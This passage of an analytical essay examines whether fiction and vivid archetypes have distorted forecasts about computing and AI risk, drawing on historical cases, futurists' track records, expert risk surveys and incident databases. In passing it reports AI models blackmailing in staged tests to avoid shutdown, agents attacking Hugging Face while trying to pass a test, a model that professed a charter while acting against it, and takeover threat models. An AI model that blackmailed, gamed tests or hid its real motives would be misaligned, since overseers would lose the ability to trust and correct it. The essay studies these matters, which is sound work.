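Another experiment suggests that documents of any kind may influence a model less than later training does. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) gave a model a huge number of documents about dispatchers of trading ships who follow a charter of fair rules instead of seeking profit. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they changed 164 of those examples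 to favor profit, it followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it still endorsed the charter in conversation. This evidence is indirect because the documents were not about evil machines. It also suggests that a model could lose what it learned from good stories as easily as what it learned from bad ones.

If the hypothesis is even partly true, fiction and researchers' warnings affect the risk itself as well as forecasts of it. The blackmail tests would also be weaker support for the takeover argument, because a model that copies HAL has not concluded from its own reasoning that staying switched on is useful. Better training data might be enough to fix that model. A model that had reached the conclusion itself would be harder to fix, though its threat would be no worse for the person receiving it.

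It doesn't follow that people should stop writing about the danger. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* defends the forecasting group's decision to keep publishing scenarios in which AI goes wrong. It calls any new story "a drop in the ocean" beside the thousands that exist, and says that AI companies could clean their training data if the effect turned out to be serious. Tice and colleagues found an easier method. Their models improved most when they added examples of AI behaving well and left the bad ones in.

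## What the six cases share and where they differ

The hostile machine completes the six cases. Short answers to the same four questions make them easier to compare.

| Case | Archetype | Forecast, and from whom | What happened | Who foresaw the duller harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National data bank | Big Brother | Congressmen and reporters: a federal center would become a bank of dossiers | No center; companies gathered the data, and agencies later bought or pooled it | Baran, 1966; Armer, 1968 |
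| Computer attacks | Teenage hacker; electronic Pearl Harbor | Officials: a crippling strike on infrastructure | Mostly fraud and spying, with a few very costly attacks | A House subcommittee, in part, 1984; Clapper, 2015 |
| Social credit | "Nosedive" | Journalists: one AI score for every citizen by 2020 | Blacklists and rules, mostly for businesses | French critics of automated scoring, 1970s |
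| Deepfakes | A forged video just before a vote | Law professors and the press: a fake would tip an election | No known case; much sexual abuse and fraud | Chesney and Citron, 2018 |
| Companions | The loving machine in *Her* | Very few forecasts | Flattery, dependence, lawsuits over deaths | Weizenbaum, 1976; DeepMind researchers, 2021 |
| Hostile machine | HAL 9000, Skynet | Researchers: a capable AI might seize control | No takeover; blackmail in staged tests, one large attack by agents | Christiano, 2019; Critch, 2021 |

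In most of these cases, people foresaw what the technology could do but misjudged who would use it or why. Gallagher feared that officials would compile dossiers, but data brokers compiled them first. Officials who talked about a cyber Pearl Harbor expected an enemy to get into the networks, but thieves have done most of the everyday damage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test.

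Forecasters can easily make this mistake even if no film has influenced them. An engineer in 1966 could work out from the machines that people would be able to combine files, but not who would pay for it, because that depended on prices, laws and kinds of business that did not exist yet.

Specialists usually described the duller harm early, sometimes alongside the vivid one, as Chesney and Citron did. But mentioning a danger is much easier than forecasting it. The DeepMind researchers listed overreliance on chatbots among 21 risks, which is not a prediction that it would become one of the most common. Armer deserves more credit because he explained who would want the data and estimated how fast the cost of using it would fall.

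The law only partly followed the vivid versions of these dangers. The Privacy Act bound federal agencies, the 1984 computer crime law punished break-ins, and Europe banned social scoring. But Congress regulated credit bureaus before it regulated federal files. It has also passed a law against sexual deepfakes but none against deepfakes in campaign advertisements.

### Did fiction cause the errors?

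If stories caused these errors, the errors should copy details of the plots. They should also be rarer where no story was available.

The social credit reports pass the first test better than the others. Like the characters in "Nosedive", the Chinese citizens in those reports each had a single number that determined what they could buy. But in the reports, the state controlled that number, so they did not simply retell the episode. Reagan's staff kept almost nothing from *WarGames* except the question of whether someone could break in.

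The second test counts against the claim. Officials took the image of a cyber Pearl Harbor from a real attack, so a vivid image can mislead people without being fictional. *Her* portrayed attachment to a chatbot nine years before ChatGPT, but forecasters still wrote little about AI companions, so a film about the danger was not enough to draw their attention to it.

A better test would compare two countries that adopted the same technology, where only one knew the story. No such pair exists for any of the six cases. There is good historical evidence that people borrowed images from fiction, but much less that they would have believed something different without those images.

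### Rival explanations

Lobbying can explain weak laws, such as the narrow Privacy Act, even if legislators foresaw the harm. The gaps in a country's laws are therefore a poor guide to what its people failed to expect.

American law also makes the state an easier target than companies. The Bill of Rights mainly limits government, and Congress can stop a federal project by refusing to pay for it. In 1966, a critic who wanted results had good reason to attack the government's proposed computer instead of thousands of private ones. Swedes could read Orwell too, but Sweden's 1973 law covered companies as well as officials.

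News values are harder to separate from the influence of fiction. Editors and screenwriters want much the same things in a story, including a date, a victim and a culprit. They can therefore choose similar dangers, so a news report may resemble a film even if neither profession influenced the other. This explanation fits deepfakes and social credit well, since specialists in both fields gave more accurate accounts than the headlines did.

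A single event is also easier to describe than a trend. "A cyberattack cuts power to a million Americans before 2030" needs little more to become a forecasting question. To ask whether data brokers will do more damage by 2030, someone has to define the damage, measure its current level, and decide how large an increase counts. People who had never seen a film would face the same difficulty. This difficulty probably matters most for professional forecasters, because they need questions with a clear answer.

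### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Most of the older forecasts were warnings from politicians and journalists, who gave no probability and, except in the Chinese case, usually no date. A warning can be sensible even if the danger is unlikely. Someone who thought the data center had a 5% chance of becoming an instrument of tyranny could reasonably have opposed it. The absence of tyranny since then doesn't show that this estimate was too high.

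A warning may also prevent the event. Suppose one expert thinks an unprotected power grid has a 30% chance of a crippling attack in the next ten years, and that new safety standards would reduce this to 5%. A skeptic thinks the chance is already 5% and the standards are useless. The government adopts the standards, and ten years pass without an attack. Both had given that outcome a 95% chance, so it provides no evidence about who was right.

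To tell them apart, we would need to know what happened to similar grids whose owners ignored the warning. Denmark is a rough comparison for the data bank, because it linked its government records and remained a democracy. The other cases have no comparison as good.

### Hindsight and selection

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Armer's 1968 testimony now looks like a description of the data broker industry, but the senators could not know then which of the many statements they heard would prove accurate. Undramatic forecasts can fail too, as the House subcommittee's 1984 warning about dishonest employees did.

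The choice of examples causes a separate problem, because people remember some forecasts and forget others. Suppose commentators issue 50 vivid warnings and 50 dull ones, and 20% of each kind come true. The 40 vivid failures become famous through headlines, and the 10 dull successes become famous later, when someone rediscovers them. A historian who collected only famous examples would conclude that vivid warnings are always wrong and dull ones always right, although both kinds were equally accurate.

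All six cases are well known, so they are open to this objection. Pandemic risk, which *Contagion* dramatized nine years before COVID-19, would have been a quite different seventh case.

### How novelists and futurists have scored

One remedy is to collect a person's predictions first and check them afterwards. In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research did this for Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-20th century. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked for the study. He writes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he chose these writers because they were famous for entertaining people, so nobody could say he had picked them for being right.

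Arb gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and excluded their fiction. Its researchers extracted the predictions that involved technology. They and hired graders then marked each prediction as right, wrong, or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (not suggested by any existing trend). Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions.

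These results cover predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. In the last column, ambiguous results and near misses count as failures.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, as a share of clear results | Right, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

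In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein did worst on the hardest predictions, with one right and 16 wrong.

Karnofsky called the overall record "fine". He argued that if entertainers who put in little effort could get nearly half of their less obvious predictions right, people should take today's much more careful forecasts about AI seriously. A hit rate means little without a measure of difficulty, though, because anyone can reach 90% by predicting obvious things. Arb rated difficulty, but those ratings depend on a grader's guess about what seemed obvious decades ago. Karnofsky acknowledges that there is no clear benchmark and that other people could interpret the results differently.

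The grading is also subjective. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had an AI model extract and score the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov. Ten of the predictions it extracted matched ones Arb had found, and it gave seven of those the same score as Arb did. The test was tiny, but disagreement on three out of ten is a reason not to read much into differences of a few percentage points.

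Professional futurists have done about as well as the two more accurate novelists. Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016) examines a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. A 2002 assessment found about 45% of the book's forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser thought Kahn and Wiener had been grossly overconfident, because he read them as 90–95% sure of each forecast. Karnofsky agrees that past forecasters were often overconfident but thinks they could still have useful insights.

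The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions were less accurate the further ahead they looked. His predictions for 2009 were about evenly split between true and false, but for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. The annual State of AI Report lists 33 hits among its 69 graded forecasts from 2018 to 2025, or 48%, although most looked only a year ahead. The fact that so many results fall just under 50% may reflect how bold people like their predictions to be more than how much they know.

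Arb's figures also provide a check on the pattern in the six cases, because Arb scored predictions about what technology could do separately from those about its effects on the economy or culture. Of the three writers' 216 technology predictions with clear results, 110 (51%) were right. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 173 predictions about effects, of which 61 (35%) were right. Each writer did better on technology. Scientific American's review of Asimov's 1964 predictions similarly attributes several of his misses to a lack of will rather than technical obstacles. Large solar power stations in the desert, for example, had to wait for economic and political conditions to change.

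The novelists' scores are weak evidence against the idea that spending a lifetime with stories ruins a person's judgment about the future. They don't test whether stories make people too fearful. The predictions Karnofsky quotes are mostly about inventions and space travel, and many of the wrong ones were too hopeful, such as Heinlein's expectation that medicine would conquer cancer and the common cold.

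### Scores for forecasts about AI

Nobody can yet score forecasts of an AI takeover or of AI that matches people at nearly everything, because neither has happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that most old predictions about when such AI would arrive were informal and had vague targets. It cites a study of 95 of them, in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed.

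Shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, most of them recruited through a newsletter and social media. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. If vivid fears inflate estimates generally, this group should have overestimated other AI risks.

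The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the average squared gap between each probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better:

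(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26

Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. Three related questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but all three forecasts erred toward too little alarm. The ratings also describe what a company thinks its models could do, not harm that has occurred.

The same people predicted several test scores well but greatly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains part of the gap. As in the older cases, forecasters predicted what the technology could do better than they predicted the business that would grow around it. They also overestimated public concern, with a median forecast that 2% of Americans would call computers or advancing technology the country's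 most important problem. Only about 0.6% did.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is closer to fiction. It is a month-by-month scenario about an invented company, OpenBrain, whose systems become superintelligent. AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, estimates in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as it had predicted, and that most of its descriptions were on track. These included systems that could help hackers or terrorists, and the much duller problem of models that flatter their users. The group graded its own work, and it admits that some of the descriptions were already true when it published them. The grades also cover only the first year, which is the least dramatic part of the plot.

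Staff at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had expected slower progress and found the scenario farfetched in 2025. A year later, one of them wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions seemed "scarily close to our reality". Resemblance to a film plot is therefore a poor reason to reject a forecast.

A more conventional warning still has no proper score. In February 2018, 26 experts forecast rapid growth in cybercrime and the misuse of drones over the following decade, according to the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*. Reported cybercrime losses have risen steeply since then, so the experts were right about the direction. But the forecast set no threshold for "rapid growth", and nobody knows how much of the increase came from AI.

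Short-term scores may reveal little about the largest risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyzes a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, including experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions. By the time of the analysis, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Participants' accuracy on these had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple prediction that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about rare events that did not occur, so someone who ignores every dramatic danger will usually score well over a few years.

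### Which cases support the claim

China's social credit system is the best evidence that a fictional image can accompany a badly exaggerated forecast. The forecast had a date, people named the fictional story they had in mind, and the predicted single score never existed. But journalists were mainly responsible for the mistake, and specialists on China corrected it. The cyber Pearl Harbor case is good evidence that officials exaggerated a risk, but its archetype came from history rather than fiction. The data bank case supports the claim only for newspapers and perhaps the public.

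The companion chatbot case is evidence against the idea that fiction portrays AI only as a villain, and it involved no vivid fear that could have crowded out the real harm. In the data bank, deepfake and hostile machine cases, the people who took the dramatic danger seriously often described the duller one too, which is evidence against the idea that dramatic dangers crowd out duller ones among specialists. This may still have happened among journalists and legislators in the data bank and deepfake cases, but nobody has measured how much attention each danger received.

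We can't tell from the hostile machine case whether fiction has inflated estimates of the probability of a takeover. A few years without a takeover would be consistent with both high and low estimates, as with the cyber Pearl Harbor.

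## Which AI risks forecasters expect today

None of the six cases shows what AI forecasters believe now. If stories about hostile machines still distort their judgment, we would expect forecasters to rank the threat from a single powerful machine well above other dangers, and to ignore or underrate harms that are diffuse, commercial or emergent. Several surveys let us check both predictions.

### What researchers feared in 2020

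In a 2020 survey, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely various explanations were. Seventy-five replied. One explanation was a takeover by a single superintelligence, the scenario most people remember from Bostrom's book. Two came from Christiano's article about losing control without one dominant machine. The other two were a war that AI had made worse and deliberate misuse. Researchers could also assign probability to "other scenarios".

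The median estimate for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, so these researchers as a group did not consider the single superintelligence much more likely than the others. They may have earlier, because 69% said they had lowered their estimate for it since their first year in the field. Some may have lowered it because they decided a different catastrophe would happen first, not because they came to find it implausible.

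The researchers disagreed widely around these medians. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one researcher, and 77% of the researchers gave at least one scenario 5% or less. Few were confident in their answers. Loss of control to machines remained the main worry overall, since the median researcher gave the superintelligence scenario and Christiano's two a combined 50%.

"Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20%, and most of the ones researchers described had never appeared in a published account. At least some specialists were therefore worried about dangers that had no well-known story. But Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked only about existential catastrophes, so their results can't show whether the same researchers were neglecting smaller or slower harms.

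### Ranking 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study with three rounds between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey separately, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers in the next round. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round.

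The experts considered 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk they knew well, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). If an expert gave the levels 10, 10, 30, 30 and 20 points, that forecast would have a mean severity of 3.4 and a 20% chance of catastrophe. A harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or caused the collapse of democracy worldwide.

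Experts gave these five risks the highest mean severity ratings, assuming governments and companies took no extra precautions. The last column classifies each risk by the definition the experts read.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | Misuse, a hostile system or an accident |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | Commercial and emergent, from a race between developers |
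| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | Deliberate |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | Control by a few, often through ordinary business |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Diffuse and unintended |

Of the five categories, only weapons and cyberattacks always involve someone who intends harm. The five do not include the category closest to Skynet, AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. These results give little support to the idea that film plots dominate expert opinion.

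The order is only rough because the five scores are almost the same. Ranking the risks by their chance of causing a catastrophe would also give a different order. The experts gave AI that pursues its own goals about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, higher than the figure for false information. Some takeover scenarios also belong under the category of dangerous capabilities, which covers deception and AI systems that copy themselves.

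The experts then repeated the exercise, assuming that governments and companies made practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risks. Their estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell to 7%. It stayed above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. Environmental harm and inequality build up slowly and have no villain, yet the experts considered them among the hardest to control.

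All these probabilities are high. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if no extra precautions are taken. Saeri and colleagues caution that the participants were risk specialists rather than proven forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The definition of catastrophe was also broad. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would reach $100 billion, even while most people were doing well.

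### Why overreliance came eighth and twentieth

Saeri and colleagues also asked every expert to name up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. If everyone had used all three choices and the choices had been spread evenly across the risks, each risk would have appeared on 12.5% of the lists. Weapons and cyberattacks appeared most often, on 26.8% of the lists, followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared reality (21.6% each).

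Overreliance and unsafe use, the category that includes emotional dependence on chatbots, came eighth among these top concerns but twentieth by severity. Part of the gap may arise because everyone could choose overreliance as a concern, but only experts who said they knew the subject rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own fields may have stood out more to them, or that the experts cared about things the severity scale did not capture.

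The scale gives a good reason to take the second explanation seriously. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists the ten areas of harm that it covered:

- physical harm
- damage to infrastructure
- damage to property
- financial loss
- environmental damage
- toxic content
- unequal treatment
- human and civil rights
- democratic norms
- privacy

None of them covers loneliness, dependence or the loss of a skill. If companion chatbots made ten million people somewhat lonelier, an expert would have to express that damage as deaths, money or lost rights, or leave it out. One participant justified a rating for the loss of human agency partly by citing the suicides that dependence on AI might cause.

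Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that the thresholds may be easier to picture for security harms than for gradual social change, which could affect the ratings. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues found that people who struggled to imagine an illness's symptoms thought they were less likely to get it. If the same effect occurred here, experts would have underrated gradual harms even if no film had influenced them.

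One written comment is weak evidence against the idea that vivid fears about AI crowd out duller ones. An expert listed AI with its own goals as a top concern for "classic Bostrom/Yudkowsky reasons", but also chose the loss of human agency. The expert predicted that people would neglect this second risk and thought that millions of interacting AI agents might cause it.

### What the LEAP panel expects

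The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey that collects numerical forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, was devoted to major risks.

The median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, but the median member of the public gave only 35%. If films mainly inflated the fears of people who know little about AI, the public's estimate would likely be the highest.

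Assuming that such an event happens, experts thought there was a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Combining these with the 62% gives rough estimates for the earlier dates:

0.62 × 0.50 = 31% by 2035

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16% by 2031

Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. An infrastructure error is a dull cause, with no enemy or intention behind it. It can also be emergent, for example if several power companies rely on the same faulty program.

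The panel also considered an extreme outcome, an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. Experts gave separate answers for a world where AI is only a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
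| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The 1% for 2030 doesn't directly contradict the Delphi study's much higher figures. Killing a tenth of humanity would mean more than 800 million deaths, whereas the Delphi study counted a million deaths or a large enough financial loss as a catastrophe.

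The panel did consider cybercrime, which is a diffuse harm. Many respondents expected AI-enabled deception, including deepfakes and messages written for a particular victim, to drive the losses. Assuming rapid AI progress, experts gave a one-in-four chance that reported losses would reach at least $93 billion by 2031.

The panel also considered whether democracy would slowly decline. China and Russia are the only two of the world's ten largest economies that the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index classifies as authoritarian. Experts expected about the same number in 2040 when they did not assume a particular speed of AI progress. When they assumed rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian too. Those who expected more authoritarian governments argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship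 and repression. Experts therefore still consider a Big Brother state possible, as one result of gradual political change.

### Frameworks, laws and recorded incidents

The 24 categories in the Delphi study come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects risks from published frameworks and now contains 1,725 from 74 sources. The categories include commercial and emergent harms, such as competition between developers and failures that spread among AI agents. The frameworks cover more than the deliberate harm a villain would cause. In the repository's first version, from 2024, they presented about 35% of their risks as intentional and 37% as unintentional, and left the rest unspecified.

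Policy documents have larger gaps in the risks they cover. AGORA is a collection of AI laws, regulations and other governance documents kept by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Multi-agent risks and power centralization are among the risks it covers least. Yet the Delphi experts ranked power centralization fourth by severity and second among their top concerns, so the people who write rules neglect this risk more than those who assess it.

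There are other possible reasons besides stories. Competition law already deals with some kinds of corporate power, and a law about prices or mergers might never mention AI. It is also easier for legislators to require a company to test its model than to decide how much power the company should have. For multi-agent risks, the simplest explanation is that few organizations used large teams of AI agents until recently.

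A third source is an MIT tracker that sorts reports from the AI Incident Database into the same 24 categories. Fraud and scams are prominent in it, but they were not among the five most severe risks in the Delphi study, nor among the five most common concerns. Participants may have neglected them, but a frequent harm can also do less total damage than a rare one. Some participants thought the total damage from fraud and scams was already large. One estimated that AI-assisted financial scams exceeded $20 billion a year, a rate that would reach the $100 billion threshold in five years.

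Recorded deaths involving AI also look little like those in films. In *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three public databases for fatal or nearly fatal incidents and sorted them into five groups: robots, essential services, hazardous guidance, algorithmic recommendations and conversational agents. Of these, only robots are a stock figure of science fiction. Tuovinen describes the findings as tentative.

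CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, another review of incidents, identifies six mechanisms of harm. Three are unintentional: AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm, which results from how an organization uses a system in a particular setting. The review found only a weak link so far between a model's capabilities and the risk of harm, since many incidents involved simple, single-purpose programs. It warns that policies aimed only at models could neglect integration harms and poor oversight. This would be a different kind of neglect, caused by focusing on the most impressive systems rather than on the settings where people use them.

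### Why incident counts miss diffuse harm

Incident records are too incomplete to be the standard for judging forecasts. A harm usually enters a database built from news reports only if somebody notices it, connects it to AI and tells a journalist. A woman rejected for a job by a faulty screening program may assume that another applicant was better. Even if the program rejects 10,000 people in the same way, the database may contain no record of it.

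A single recorded incident can have one victim or millions. The AI Incident Database (2025) has one entry for a weakness in a hiring platform that reportedly exposed data on around 64 million job applicants, and another for more than 100,000 chatbot conversations that a sharing feature reportedly left open to the public.

The AI Incident Database (2026) lists 12 entries for May to July 2026 under privacy, identity and reputation, and 11 under agents and cybersecurity. Eight concerned public institutions and automated decisions, including access to social benefits. The lower count doesn't mean automated decisions do the least harm, because one faulty benefits system can affect thousands of people for years.

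The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, tracks AI incidents and hazards using data from a news service and lists about 19,400 of them. A single entry, dated November 27, 2026, covers more than 1,000 breaches of personal data in South Korea. Its AI-written summary places them in the first ten months of 2023, so the date or the summary is probably wrong. The list is useful for finding examples, but a rise in its total could reflect more harm, more journalism about AI or a change in how software groups the stories.

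The AI Incident Database has tried to record some diffuse damage. Its review of August to October 2025 linked 38 incidents to "epistemic harms", which change how people interpret what they see even after someone has exposed a particular fake. The category is sensible, but the database depends on individual reports, and nobody reports a slight decline in the public's willingness to believe genuine videos.

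### What a question about one event leaves out

Forecasting questions can have the same weakness. The Forecasting Research Institute says LEAP's main harm question is about "an AI-driven event". The natural reading is that a single event must kill 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, so harm spread over many separate events would not count, however large the total.

Suppose 100 million people ask chatbots for medical advice, and each year bad advice leads to the death of one in a million of them. The result is 100 deaths a year, twice the threshold, but they happen in different places and for different reasons. Or suppose pricing software makes 100 million households pay $200 a year too much. After five years the cost is:

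100,000,000 × $200 × 5 = $100 billion

Neither harm would clearly count as a yes to LEAP's question, so a forecaster who expected both could still give a low probability without making a mistake.

The two thresholds also require very different amounts of harm. The prediction market question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts each death as $10 million in damage. At that rate, the 50 deaths in LEAP's question would equal $500 million, and the financial threshold is 200 times that. A train crash could easily meet LEAP's test, but hardly any single commercial harm could. This may be one reason forecasters named infrastructure, cyberattacks and weapons as the likely causes, so their answers are not a ranking of AI's dangers in general.

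The prediction market has an explicit rule that only a single event counts, not cumulative damage. Many other questions also use thresholds of deaths or damage. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* discusses several, including $100 billion in damage or a million deaths, $1 trillion in damage, and the death of at least 10% of the world's population. Such thresholds are much easier to check than gradual damage.

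Strict rules can exclude a well-documented event. LEAP also asked when the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the order because Anthropic had already released both models.

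The answer format can matter even more. In a 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. A change in beliefs about AI could not explain a gap that large. The gap is a reason to trust comparisons within a survey more than comparisons between surveys, and to be careful about attributing a high estimate to films.

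Forecasters do consider diffuse harms when asked about them. LEAP's cybercrime question covers total reported losses for each year. The median expert's forecasts for slow progress add up to more than $100 billion from 2026 to 2029, without any event large enough to satisfy the harm question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that, earlier in the survey, the median expert expected 15% of American adults to use AI for companionship every day by 2030, about two and a half times the current share. That forecast covers use, not harm, but it suggests that experts recognize how common AI companions may become.

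*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in the eighth wave, which began in April 2026, the panel also assessed AI's effects on how well people solve problems, make difficult decisions, form meaningful relationships and think creatively. Critics accuse forecasters of ignoring diffuse effects like these, which will be harder to score than a cyberattack.

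A broader question can also bring opposing groups closer together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, people who were very worried about AI and people who were skeptical of the danger differed by about 20 percentage points on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and neither group moved much toward the other after long discussion. But when the question covered the next thousand years and included major population declines and very low self-reported well-being as well as extinction, the skeptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40%. The longer period probably explains much of the skeptics' higher figure. Even so, someone who looked only at the first question would conclude that the skeptics saw almost no danger from AI.

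Using AI forecasters would not remove this problem. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that they now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Nobody yet knows how far their accuracy falls on other types of question, including conditional ones like LEAP's about slow and rapid progress. If developers test these systems mainly on events with clear outcomes, they will know least about how accurate the systems are on the harms that are hardest to define.

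### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) directly tested Agar and Vilaça's claim that dramatic fears displace ordinary ones. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they ran three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger. Others saw headlines about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

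The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* found that participants remained much more concerned about biased decisions and lost jobs than about the end of humanity. If people had a small, fixed capacity for worry, their concern about present harms should have fallen. This is the best evidence so far against the idea that worry about catastrophe crowds out worry about present harms among the public.

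The study tested headlines, though, and four decades of films might affect people differently from a few minutes of reading. The participants were also members of the public, who did not have to divide anything between the two dangers and so could worry more about one without worrying less about the other.

Research funders and experts have to divide limited money and time. Money that a foundation spends on studying machine takeover is not available for studying lonely teenagers, and an expert who spends a month on a takeover scenario has a month less to study pricing software. Attention to dramatic dangers may also attract new money and new researchers, some of whom then work on less dramatic problems, so the net effect could go either way. Measuring it would require tracking grants, publications and working hours over several years to see whether work on present harms grew more slowly when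 interest in extinction rose. Hoes and Gilardi did not study this, and neither the Delphi study nor LEAP measures how experts spend their time.

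## Practices that could correct for vivid stories

Surveys of AI forecasters show less distortion than critics of science fiction expected, but an individual forecaster can still overestimate a risk that resembles a film plot or forget a dull one. Psychologists have tested several methods that reduce such errors, mostly on questions about politics and medicine. Other practices follow from the evidence, but nobody has tested them on forecasts about AI.

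### Start from similar cases

In reference class forecasting, a forecaster starts with how often something has happened in similar cases, then adjusts for what is special about the new one. If 70 of the last 100 large government computer projects finished late, the forecaster would start with a 70% chance that the next one will too. This starting figure doesn't depend on how easily anyone can picture the outcome, so the method mainly corrects inflated estimates.

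An event that has never happened needs a different calculation, because a past frequency of zero would imply that it can't happen. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance in the next period as (events + 1) ÷ (periods + 2). The United States went through the 35 years from 1991 to 2025 without a crippling computer attack, so the rule gives 1 ÷ 37, or about 2.7% a year. Adding nine similar countries that also had no such attack would make 350 country-years and lower the estimate to 1 ÷ 352, or about 0.3%. Neither reference class is obviously wrong, so forecasters should try several and publish the range.

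The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts about politics and economics for almost 20 years. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the resulting book, Collins reports that simple rules that projected the recent past forward did better than the experts. Collins suggests that people who know how often each outcome occurs should predict the most common one. That is good advice for an ordinary election, but for a rare catastrophe it would mean always predicting that it won't happen.

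### Training and scoring

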